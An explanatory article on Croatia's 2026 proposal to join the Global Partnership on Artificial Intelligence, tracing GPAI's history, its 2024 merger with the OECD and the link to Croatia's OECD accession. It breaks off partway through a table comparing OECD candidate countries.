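# Croatia's move to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

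## What Croatia asked to join, and why the OECD comes into it

In January 2026 the Croatian government took up a proposal to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. GPAI has its secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. The government's proposed decision on consent to joining, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog odluke o davanju suglasnosti za pristupanje Republike Hrvatske Globalnom partnerstvu* (2026), is a draft of 23 January from the Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation, with the date of the government session left blank. It would allow the ministry to tell the OECD Secretariat that Croatia is interested and to send a letter of intent. Such a letter opens an application, and the existing members later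 decide by consensus whether to admit the country.

GPAI began in 2020 with fourteen countries and the European Union, and partnered with the OECD in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, it now has 46 member countries besides the EU. (The Croatian draft gives 44, which comes from the OECD (2024) announcement of the new arrangement.) The members include every OECD country and eight others, among them Serbia, Malta and India, so a country can be in GPAI without being in the OECD.

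Officials and lawyers also commonly use GPAI to mean "general-purpose AI". The EU's AI Act contains rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. In a text about EU law, a "GPAI obligation" is a duty on a company that supplies such a model, and is unrelated to the partnership. Croatia is subject to the Act as an EU member, whatever the outcome of its application to the partnership.

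Beyond the role of its secretariat, the OECD matters to this application because GPAI's work is based on an OECD standard, the Recommendation on AI, which any country that wants to join must accept. Croatia is also a candidate for OECD membership, and accounts of the January step have described GPAI membership as one of the conditions for joining the OECD. The draft decision does not mention the candidacy.

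### How the OECD works

The OECD is an organisation of 38 countries whose governments compare policies, look for answers to shared problems and agree on standards. All members sit on its governing body, the OECD Council. Much of the detailed work happens in committees, each with its own policy field. In a note on Croatia, the OECD (2026) describes its technical committees as groups of expert policy makers from every member country.

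Much of what these committees produce is not legally binding. A note attached to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes five types of OECD legal instrument. A Decision binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, and an International Agreement binds its parties. A Recommendation has no legal force, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects the countries that accept it to do their best to carry it out. Ministers can also adopt declarations at high-level meetings, usually on general principles or long-term goals. The last type includes various arrangements and understandings, such as the arrangement on officially supported export credits.

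A government that ignores a Recommendation therefore breaks no law, but other governments do look at what it has done. The Council told its Digital Policy Committee to report after five years, and regularly from then on, on how countries were implementing the AI Recommendation. The OECD also runs the AI Policy Observatory, a public database of national AI strategies and policies where anyone can compare countries' measures. This puts mild pressure on members and more on candidates, because the committees examine a candidate's laws and practice before the Council decides whether to admit it.

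### The Recommendation on AI

The OECD calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and the Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation.

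Its scope depends on the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use. Inference is mainly what separates AI systems from other software. For example, a program that has learned from past cases which benefit claims look suspicious is making inferences, but a spreadsheet that calculates child benefit with a fixed formula is not.

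The Council revised this definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the OECD's definition in their rules or guidance, according to the OECD overview of the principles. Croatia is therefore already subject to the definition through EU law.

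The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles. They apply above all to "AI actors", the OECD's term for people and organisations with an active part in building, deploying or running AI systems:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
- Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. This takes in non-discrimination, data protection, labour rights and human oversight.
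- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom its output harms should be able to challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that risks causing undue harm.
- Accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks from design to retirement.

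A ministry that uses an AI system to pick out benefit claims for a closer check, for example, is an AI actor. Under the transparency principle, it should tell claimants that they are dealing with such a system and give them a general idea of what it can and cannot do. Where feasible and useful, it should explain in plain language the data and factors that led to the result. It should also give claimants who lose out enough information to contest the outcome.

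Countries that accept the Recommendation are supposed to promote its principles as well as follow them, and that responsibility falls to the government as a whole. It might create a legal right to an explanation, issue guidelines for public bodies or train caseworkers. The government chooses which, and qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context" give it a good deal of discretion. Two countries could therefore both apply the principle in good faith and treat the same claimant quite differently.

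The second half makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research and development; foster the data, computing infrastructure and know-how on which AI depends; shape rules and policies that let trustworthy AI move from research into use and that work across borders; build skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and co-operate internationally. Governments should review their existing regulation, use training and social protection to help workers whom AI displaces, and develop internationally comparable indicators of AI research and use. They need only "consider" public investment in research and experiments that let developers test systems in a controlled environment. The recommendation on co-operation covers work in the OECD and other international forums, so taking part in a body like GPAI is one way of acting on it.

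In May 2024 the Council revised the whole text. A five-year report had found the Recommendation still relevant but in need of updating, especially because of generative AI. The new version covers misinformation and disinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The revision also added the provision on overriding or retiring a dangerous system and the explicit mention of environmental sustainability. The Council put more emphasis on making different countries' rules work together, and it moved the passages on traceability and risk management under accountability.

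Some headings changed too. GPAI's *Frame for the Letter of intent*, a template for applicants, lists the second principle as "Human-centred values and fairness". That is the wording from before 2024, so the template appears to be older than the revision. A country that accepts the Recommendation now accepts the longer text.

### What adherence means

Adherence is a country's formal declaration that it accepts an OECD standard. Countries outside the organisation can also adhere, and the Council expressly invites them to do so in the Recommendation on AI. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists those that adhered on the first day: the OECD's 36 members at the time and six non-members, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Croatia was not among them. The OECD now counts 47 adherents.

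A country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation makes a political commitment, as it would with any Recommendation. It should promote and implement the five principles and build the five recommendations into its national policies and international co-operation, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms. Adherence does not by itself change domestic law, and there is no penalty for failing to meet the commitment.

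For GPAI, though, adherence is a condition of entry. The OECD requires an applicant to show commitment to the values in the Recommendation "by adherence thereto", an active role in advancing responsible AI, and the capacity to nominate experts. The applicant must also pay €20,000 a year. The explanatory note to the Croatian draft words the first condition slightly differently, with a country showing its commitment by adhering to "those values". The difference could matter in the OECD's vocabulary, since a government can act in line with a standard for years without formally adhering to it. The OECD defines "Adherents" as members and those non-members that have formally adhered, so the English condition most naturally refers to formal adherence.

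### How a country enters the OECD

Joining the OECD itself is a much larger undertaking. The interested country first sends a written request, and the Council then decides whether to open accession discussions. The members have had criteria for this decision since 2004. According to a later OECD paper on membership, a report that year by the Japanese ambassador Noboru named four: like-mindedness, being a "significant player", mutual benefit and global considerations. In 2017 the Council adopted a fuller framework for assessing prospective members.

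If the Council opens discussions, it adopts an accession roadmap, which sets the terms, conditions and process for that country. The roadmap lists the reviews that the committees will carry out. It can also contain more routine legal requirements. Under Indonesia's roadmap, for example, the country must conclude an agreement on the OECD's privileges and immunities before the Council can decide to invite it.

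The committee reviews are the core of the process. Each committee assesses whether the candidate is willing and able to implement the OECD legal instruments in its field, and compares the candidate's policies with what the OECD regards as best practice. According to an OECD description of the procedure, the reviews often end in recommendations for change, and the candidate may have to amend laws or alter how its administration works. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding on members, but it carries more weight for a candidate because the committees can consider the candidate's readiness to follow it.

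When a committee has finished, it gives the Council a formal opinion. There is no deadline, and according to the OECD the pace depends on how quickly the candidate supplies information and responds to the recommendations. The time taken has varied widely. The Council decided to open discussions with Lithuania and Costa Rica on the same day in April 2015, but Lithuania became a member in July 2018 and Costa Rica in May 2021, according to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*.

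The Council then decides whether to invite the candidate. The decision must be unanimous, so one member can block an entry that every committee supports. Business at OECD's *Accession to the OECD* notes that Council members may also add more political conditions to those in the roadmap. The OECD can also end a candidacy. The Council opened discussions with Russia in 2007, and the OECD ended them after a Council meeting on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

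An invited country first signs an accession agreement and completes the steps its constitution requires, usually ratification by parliament. It becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument of accession with the French government, which keeps the OECD's founding convention. Countries that joined through the processes opened since 2007 also agreed to keep reporting to certain committees after joining about the changes they had promised.

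Croatia has been in the OECD accession process since January 2022 and was still in talks with the committees when the GPAI proposal reached the government four years later. The general accession procedure does not require GPAI membership. If it is a condition for Croatia, the requirement must come from a more specific source, such as Croatia's own roadmap, a committee's recommendation or a political understanding with the members.

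## How GPAI was founded and became part of the OECD, 2018 to 2025

GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an international panel of AI experts. The two governments called for an "international study group" on AI on 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted that year's summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed that government experts sit alongside scientists, companies and civil society, with a small permanent structure to support them. The group would work independently, pool research on AI and look early at its effects on citizens.

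That December the two governments announced a mandate for the group, now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would guide AI policy by writing reports and assessments at its members' request. Its subjects would include science, the economy, human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary on GPAI's history, the panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

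Canada and France then tried to win over the rest of the G7. By the 2019 Biarritz summit, every member except the United States supported the panel. Fox News reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, later told the press that the Trump administration had found the plan "overly focused on regulation" and not enough on research and commercialisation. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) adds that White House officials feared the group would harm American technology firms, although it could not regulate companies and its recommendations would not be binding.

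The United States reversed its position and joined GPAI at a virtual meeting of G7 technology ministers on 28 May 2020. Kratsios told the Associated Press that it did so because democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" against civil liberties, in an interview published by The Public's Radio as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*.

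American membership also changed the project. In Brookings' account, the panel became a "partnership" because the US administration did not want the name to recall the IPCC. Washington also supported a secretariat at the OECD and the use of the OECD AI Principles as the common foundation. Canada and France found the OECD convenient but had wanted an independent institution that they would lead. The two ideas still competed four years later, when the members had to decide GPAI's future.

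### From fifteen founders to 29 members

The founders announced GPAI on 15 June 2020. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists them as Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the European Union and the seven G7 countries. They wanted to close the gap between theory and practice on AI by supporting research and applied projects.

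Experts from business, government, universities and civil society would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They would also study how AI could help with COVID-19. The example themes for the earlier panel had not included commercialisation, so the American complaint may well be partly why the innovation and commercialisation group was created.

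Besides the OECD secretariat, GPAI had two national centres to support the experts' projects: CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, and a Paris centre at Inria, the French research institute for digital science. According to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), Montreal supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Paris supported the other two. In December 2023 the members chose NICT, a Japanese institute, to host a third centre in Tokyo for work on generative AI.

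Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined GPAI by the end of 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye followed in November 2022. Six more admissions brought the membership to 29 by March 2024, counting the EU.

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), members had no legally binding rights or obligations, but they were expected to fund the secretariat in equal shares. GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI principles instead of writing norms or policy, and it stayed out of national defence. If someone objected to a proposal, a two-thirds majority normally decided. GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD, and its publications had to carry a disclaimer to that effect.

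Ministers approved these terms in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, along with the first of four declarations that Croatia later accepted. In GPAI's Tokyo declaration (2022), they reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles and opposed unlawful and irresponsible uses of AI that conflict with the members' shared values. They encouraged governments to work more closely with GPAI's experts. They also welcomed further contributions from members to the secretariat and a proposed common fund for projects, which suggests money was already a concern.

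The next declaration, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), came from New Delhi on 13 December and contained more about what governments should do at home. Ministers undertook to advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI within their own jurisdictions, "as appropriate" through regulation, policies and standards. They also promised to take up GPAI projects that suited their national priorities. They made sustainable agriculture a new theme, supported India's plans for fairer access to computing power and data, and agreed to seek more members among low- and middle-income countries.

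The same ministers committed to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity", and less than seven months later they announced a joint body with the OECD.

### Why GPAI joined forces with the OECD

The immediate cause was that the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. The members had spent part of that year negotiating a new one without success, so they extended the existing agreement to 30 June 2024 to give themselves time. This account comes from GPAI's concept note (2024), which the secretariat wrote for the members and which is the annex to the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024. The note contains no explanation of why the talks failed.

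A working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. It proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The members chose the joint body on 7 March. Their representatives approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object, two days before the hosting arrangement ran out.

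Brookings' commentary, which firmly supports the merger, points to older problems. The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat's need for money became clear only slowly, and staff came and went. Governments also found it very hard to pay for working groups run through another country's national centre. Because Canada and France organised all the substantive work, other members felt that GPAI belonged to those two countries.

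Brookings regards confusion about GPAI's purpose as the most basic problem. Many experts joined believing they would help make AI policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make policy in forums such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little that was useful. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was working on ways to classify AI systems and track AI incidents.

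Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also criticised GPAI's influence, concluding in *Global AI governance* that its members had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful governance initiatives, even though it had fewer members than bodies such as UNESCO. However, they discuss GPAI only briefly in a survey of many institutions, and they judge it on a task that its own terms largely excluded. Their criticism applies more to the 2018 plan, which was for a panel that would guide policy, than to GPAI as it was in 2022.

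The best case for GPAI's output comes from its Montreal centre, CEIMIA, which counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects by March 2024 and classed 34 of the deliverables as applied. It had put more than C$3.5 million into projects and obtained more than C$7.7 million in further funding or partnerships. The United Kingdom gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts, and Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data while exposing less of it. So foreign governments could fund a national centre, at least for projects that interested them. But CEIMIA was reporting on its own performance, its totals include projects outside GPAI, and the number of deliverables is weak evidence that anyone changed a policy.

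Some members also spoke well of the old GPAI. In GOV.SI's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI*, the Slovenian government describes it as a place where like-minded countries coordinated policy, and notes that Slovenian experts were active in its working groups. Even Brookings calls the near-doubling of the membership an impressive diplomatic achievement.

The ministers' own declarations, though, support the critics on funding and visibility. The ministers looked for more funding in 2022, and in 2023 they promised to make GPAI's outputs better known and to help governments adopt them where feasible. GPAI seems to have run real projects on unreliable funding and had little effect on policy.

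India, which chaired GPAI in 2024, hoped to bring in more developing countries, reduce duplication between AI bodies and eventually expand GPAI to 65 members, according to Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024). The agreement gave GPAI no regulatory powers, although the article's headline called it a future "global AI regulator".

The joint body was also cheaper for members. A country outside the OECD would initially pay €20,000 a year, compared with the €54,000 GPAI members had been paying towards the secretariat. The OECD's core budget would cover most of the cost, and two secretariats would no longer be doing overlapping work.

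### The New Delhi Declaration and the count of 44

Ministers announced the new arrangement at their meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. GPAI's New Delhi Declaration (2024) sets out an "integrated partnership" of all OECD and GPAI countries, under the GPAI name and based on the OECD Recommendation on AI. The ministers agreed that all members would take part equally, whether or not they belonged to the OECD, and that GPAI's expert group would combine with the OECD's.

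They also reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, so a country that accepts the declaration endorses a UNESCO standard along with the OECD one. This adds little for Croatia, because all of UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021.

The rule for admitting countries became stricter. Under the 2022 terms, two-thirds of the members could approve a decision. The New Delhi Declaration requires consensus on new members, observers and work priorities, so a single member can now block an applicant.

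The new GPAI had 44 member countries, made up of the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU also takes part but is not included in the 44. The old GPAI had 28 member countries, so the merger added 16, all of them OECD members.

Twenty-two of the EU's 27 member states belong to the OECD, and all 22 were now in GPAI. The other five, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania, would have to apply separately, because the EU's own seat did not make them members.

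The concept note gave automatic membership to "current" OECD and GPAI countries at the launch and let other countries join by consensus. On a literal reading, a country that joined the OECD later would still have to apply to GPAI, but the note did not address that case directly.

The reorganised GPAI Council, made up of the members' ministers, met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. In GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024), the ministers confirmed that the organisation would keep the name GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They committed to further analysis and work on best practices, on subjects including employment, data protection, intellectual property, risk, the environment, biotechnology and the gap between richer and poorer countries. They also promised to support the publication of GPAI's work and looked forward to new members.

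Serbia and Slovakia were to co-chair GPAI in 2025, and the ministers agreed to meet next in Bratislava. A Council of the EU document gives the planned dates as 25 and 26 November 2025 and mentions a draft "Bratislava Declaration". The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists only the four texts from Tokyo, New Delhi and Belgrade, so Croatia accepted every declaration on the list.

### Who decides what

The concept note and the OECD's current description of GPAI divide the work as follows.

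| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI Council | Ministers from all members; senior representatives of business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community and the centres also attend | Gives general direction, adopts declarations and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| GPAI Plenary | All members, with observers who have no say in decisions | Decides on new members, the work programme, the budget and publications |
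| Steering Group | Interested members, the EU, the centres, outside groups and leaders of the expert groups | Prepares proposals for the Plenary but takes no decisions |
| Secretariat | OECD staff | Drafts documents, organises meetings and carries out the work programme |
| Expert community | More than 500 specialists | Gives advice and works on projects |
| Centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo | Inria, CEIMIA and NICT, each with funding from its own country | Propose and run practical projects |

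The Plenary is the most important of these for an applicant because it decides whether to admit a country. It meets twice a year and can decide in writing between meetings. The Council then welcomes the new member at ministerial level. The country that chairs the Council normally pays for its meeting.

For a GPAI report, the Secretariat first writes an outline with the relevant experts. The Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on the outline, and the Secretariat and experts write the full text. Once the Plenary has approved the report, the OECD publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

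Experts and centres can also pursue projects outside the official programme, but they must give the members three weeks to comment, use a separate "affiliated" brand and find their own funding. This leaves experts some freedom, but reports that carry GPAI's full name now need government approval. This is quite different from the independent study group that Canada and France had in mind in 2018.

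Joining the expert community became easier. Previously, each member could nominate up to three experts for renewable three-year terms, and people could also nominate themselves. Members now nominate experts on a rolling basis with no time limit, and the Secretariat can invite others to fill gaps.

All GPAI members have the same standing in the Plenary, including on GPAI's budget. This equality has a practical limit, because the budget ultimately forms part of the OECD's overall budget, GPAI works under OECD rules of procedure, and members outside the OECD have no vote in the OECD Council.

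### What GPAI produces, and who uses it

Much of GPAI's current work involves tools and data that governments or companies can consult online. The main projects listed in GPAI (2026), a summary of the Council's February 2026 meeting, include the OECD's database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and studies of AI in agriculture. GPAI is also analysing agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

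Its best-known tool for companies is a reporting framework that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 G7 effort to agree on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers so that outsiders can compare them. The OECD launched a second version of the framework in May 2026.

This work overlaps with EU law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an article by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports a comparison by the French centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the framework's questions cover matters also addressed in the EU's AI Act or its code of practice for general-purpose models. Of those questions, 58% matched the EU requirements strongly or in part, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that has prepared its documents for the EU can therefore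 reuse much of that material, but it cannot submit the same file unchanged.

GPAI is working with countries and organisations outside its membership to develop an AI Policy Toolkit, which helps government officials map their existing policies, choose priorities and look at what other countries have done. The OECD also publishes an AI Index, which assesses how far countries have put the Recommendation on AI into practice.

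The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on media reports. According to Digital Watch's summary of his speech, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, Cormann said the monthly average had risen from 92 incidents in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect greater press interest in AI, so the figures are a better guide to public attention than to the frequency of harm.

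It is hard to say how much of this GPAI achieved itself. The OECD had its policy observatory, expert network and work on incidents before July 2024, and the merger placed much of that work under a shared name. The OECD's definition of an AI system also predates the joint body.

There is some evidence that governments have used GPAI's work. Roberts and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, note that the G7's Hiroshima Process drew on material from both the OECD and GPAI. The British and Singaporean governments valued some of the Montreal projects enough to fund them. National contact points also add entries to the policy database, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, but this does not show that governments act on the information.

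The evidence that GPAI changed national policy is much weaker. At the February 2026 meeting, ministers praised GPAI for building "important bridges between research and AI policy development", but the published summary gives no example of a law or government programme that changed as a result.

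## Croatia's OECD accession and the GPAI condition, 2022 to January 2026

Croatia applied to join the OECD on 25 January 2017, according to the Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *State Secretary Lucić*. The OECD Council opened accession discussions with Croatia, Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Peru and Romania on 25 January 2022.

Before accession talks begin, the OECD looks at how many of its legal instruments a country has already accepted. Croatia had accepted the fewest of the six candidates. The foreign minister, Gordan Grlić Radman, conceded this in September 2024, in Total Croatia News' *Gordan Grlić Radman*, but argued that the number no longer mattered. Once talks are under way, OECD committees check a candidate's compliance with the instruments again, whether or not it has formally accepted them. At that stage the number of favourable committee opinions matters instead,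 and the minister said Croatia had the most.

OECD ministers adopted Croatia's roadmap on 10 June 2022. Brazil, Bulgaria, Peru and Romania got theirs the same day, according to N1's *Roadmap for Croatia's accession to OECD adopted* (2022), but Argentina did not. The process formally began in July. On 27 October Croatia submitted its initial memorandum, in which a candidate compares its laws and practice with the OECD's instruments.

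According to the OECD, the roadmap provides for reviews by 25 technical committees. When the talks opened, the OECD expected the reviews to concentrate on trade and investment, public governance, corruption, and the environment and climate, a list that did not include AI, according to Total Croatia News' *OECD Opens Membership Negotiations with Croatia*.

Croatia also had to undergo two Economic Surveys, in which the OECD analyses a country's economy and recommends reforms. The Croatian Ministry of Finance's *Croatia and OECD* describes this as an obligation to be met within two years. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann presented the first survey in Zagreb on 21 September 2023 and the second on 30 January 2026, so they were 28 months apart.

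### The target dates

The OECD initially declined to set a date. The dates that Croatian officials and Cormann later gave were all in 2026, but they did not all refer to the same event.

On 12 July 2025 Cormann said in Dubrovnik that a political decision on Croatia's accession could come during 2026 (Hina, *Political decision on Croatia's OECD membership in 2026, says Cormann*, 2025). Croatia would then still have to sign and ratify an accession agreement. Croatian ministers usually spoke of membership itself rather than the political decision.

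In August 2025, when an OECD team came to Zagreb to discuss the draft of the second survey, the finance ministry said that Croatia could complete its accession faster than any country to date, according to Lider's *Croatia Enters Final Phase of Accession to the OECD*. That was no longer possible, because Lithuania had taken three years and three months from the opening of talks to membership, and Croatia had passed that mark in the spring.

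Prime Minister Andrej Plenković met Cormann in Paris on 9 December 2025 and gave the first detailed count of Croatia's progress. He wrote that Croatia had met the requirements of 20 of the 25 committees and 25 of the 26 subcommittees, and should become a member in 2026. Lozancic (2025), writing for the Croatian broadcaster HRT, cites a more exact timetable from HRT's reporter in Paris, in which the technical part would end by late January and the legal formalities and votes in the OECD Council would follow. The economy minister, Ante Šušnjar, said that Croatia also had to settle bilateral issues, including one about trade practices between Europe and the United States. Individual OECD members evidently had requests of their own, besides those of the committees.

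Cormann then presented the second survey at a session of the Croatian government on 30 January 2026. The government's statement *Thanks to the strong commitment of the Government, Croatia has made fantastic progress* describes the survey as a major step in an accession that should be complete that year. Cormann praised Croatia's "excellent progress" and supported its membership, but gave no date for a Council vote. Plenković expected the survey to show what Croatia still had to do "in the next few months".

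The technical part was therefore probably not over by the end of January. Four days after Cormann's visit, Plenković was still speaking of "remaining criteria" (Badovinac 2026). Croatia took up the GPAI proposal during this final stage, when the government had strong reason to clear any remaining obstacles to an invitation. The draft decision is dated 23 January, one week before the visit. The timing makes a link to the accession plausible but does not establish one.

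### Where AI comes into the accession

The Digital Policy Committee, which prepared the Recommendation on AI, would review a candidate's AI policy, and its Working Party on AI Governance does more detailed work. Besides the Recommendation on AI, the OECD's digital instruments include its privacy guidelines, which date from 1980, and a 2021 Recommendation on access to data and data sharing.

The OECD counts all its members as adherents to the AI Recommendation, so Croatia would adhere to it by joining the organisation, if it had not already done so. Because GPAI also requires adherence, joining the OECD more clearly helps a country join GPAI than the reverse.

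Under GPAI's 2024 concept note, Slovakia, which chaired the working party, co-chaired the GPAI Plenary with India for the rest of that year. The countries in the working party's bureau, its leading group, joined GPAI's Steering Group for the same period. Officials who deal with a candidate's AI policy at the OECD may therefore also represent their governments in GPAI, and could easily suggest that the candidate join it.

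The OECD has published some of the material from the accession reviews, including the background report its Secretariat wrote for the Employment, Labour and Social Affairs Committee's discussion with Croatia. If the Digital Policy Committee asked Croatia to join GPAI, the request would probably be in the equivalent report or the committee's formal opinion.

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* includes a note on Croatia, based on a survey and interviews that the OECD conducted in 2024 about the EU plan. The OECD wrote such a note for every EU member state, including the 22 that already belonged to the organisation. The note is separate from Croatia's accession review, although its findings may well have been useful to the committee.

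Croatia's accession legislation also covered AI. In September 2025 the government sent parliament amendments to five judicial laws that it presented as necessary for OECD membership. They included a new criminal offence of endangering life and property with an AI system, according to *Government submits amendments to judicial laws for OECD accession* (Ferenčić, 2025). This does not show that the OECD asked for the offence, because the package also dealt with the courts, criminal procedure, the anti-corruption office and whistleblowers, and a government can add its own proposals to a bill that parliament has to pass for other reasons. Reports that describe the whole package as an OECD requirement miss this distinction, and reports about GPAI could have done the same.

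### Who called GPAI a condition?

The claim that GPAI membership is a condition for Croatia's entry into the OECD has no clear origin. No statement to that effect by the OECD or a named Croatian official has come to light, so it is impossible to check whether "condition" meant a binding requirement or was used loosely for one of many tasks.

Croatian officials have usually been quick to mention the OECD when a measure was related to accession. The finance ministry described the two Economic Surveys as obligatory, and Lider called the second "a mandatory prerequisite". In August 2025 the finance minister at the time, Marko Primorac, said a new system for screening foreign investment was very important for entry. Plenković mentioned the new law on state-owned companies after the December meeting with Cormann.

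The Croatian government's (Vlada Republike Hrvatske) draft decision on GPAI does not mention Croatia's OECD candidacy. Two weeks later, the government prepared slides for its National Council for Digital Transformation, titled *Nacionalno vijeće za digitalnu transformaciju* (2026). The slides list GPAI under the heading "Croatia on the global map of artificial intelligence", next to a summit in India and the national AI plan, and do not present it as an accession task.

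*Minister Habijan attends meeting on joining Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, an undated notice from the Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation, has the same emphasis. In it, the minister, Damir Habijan, supports GPAI's future plans and hopes that Croatia can contribute more actively. The notice does not connect this with OECD accession either.

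These omissions count against a well-known formal condition, but a request in correspondence between Zagreb and Paris could easily leave no trace in such documents. Plenković called OECD membership Croatia's remaining strategic goal in foreign policy, so a ministry that wanted colleagues to approve a new international commitment with an annual fee would have had a very good argument if the OECD required it. But the explanatory note to the draft gives no reason specific to Croatia. It describes only GPAI's history, aims and admission procedure. If someone compiled the note mainly from GPAI's own material, they could have left out a real accession request because that material did not contain it.

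Croatia also has a precedent for joining an OECD body during accession. It became a member of the OECD's Working Party on Bribery in October 2023 and a party to the anti-bribery convention in January 2024, according to the Croatian Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation's *Croatia successfully concludes discussion in OECD Working Party on Bribery*. The working party later reviewed Croatia and gave its opinion as part of the accession. The same ministry proposed joining GPAI, so it knew how to describe such a link to accession when there was one. The comparison is limited, however, because the convention is a binding treaty and the working party monitors compliance with it, whereas GPAI's members have no comparable legal obligations and GPAI does not review OECD candidates.

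### Would joining the OECD bring GPAI membership with it?

Requiring a candidate to join GPAI first would make little sense if every new OECD member entered it automatically. The concept note gave automatic membership only to countries that were in the OECD or GPAI at the launch. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* likewise lists conditions for countries that want to join, with no exception for future OECD members. No country joined the OECD between the merger of July 2024 and January 2026, so the members had not had to decide whether a new OECD member would enter GPAI automatically.

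On a literal reading, Croatia could join the OECD and become its only member outside GPAI. It would then help fund GPAI's secretariat through the OECD's core budget but have no say in the Plenary. The OECD and Croatia both had a practical reason to avoid this, and an early application to GPAI was an easy way to do so. This seems to be the best explanation for a link between the two processes, although neither side has given it publicly.

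Only GPAI members outside the OECD pay the fee, so Croatia would owe it for a short time at most if it joined the OECD soon after GPAI. The Croatian draft provides for annual fees from the state budget and does not mention that they might soon end. This is a small sign that the drafters were thinking about GPAI separately from OECD accession.

GPAI's membership may also explain why joining it came to be called a "condition" of OECD accession. Every OECD country has been a GPAI member since the merger, as the explanatory note to the Croatian draft mentions, and this could be misread to mean that a country must be in GPAI to join the OECD. But the countries that entered GPAI only through the merger had joined the OECD without being GPAI members. Costa Rica did so in May 2021, when GPAI was nearly a year old.

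### What the other candidates did

Another test of whether the OECD expected all candidates to be in GPAI is whether those outside it were moving towards membership. In 2024 the OECD also opened talks with Indonesia and Thailand, which brought the number of candidates besides Croatia to seven.

| Candidate | OECD talks opened | Adhered to the AI Recommendation on its first day, May 2019 | In GPAI at the July 2024 merger | On the GPAI list in July 2026 |
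|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bulgaria | 2022 | No | No | No |
| Peru | 2022 | Yes | No | No |
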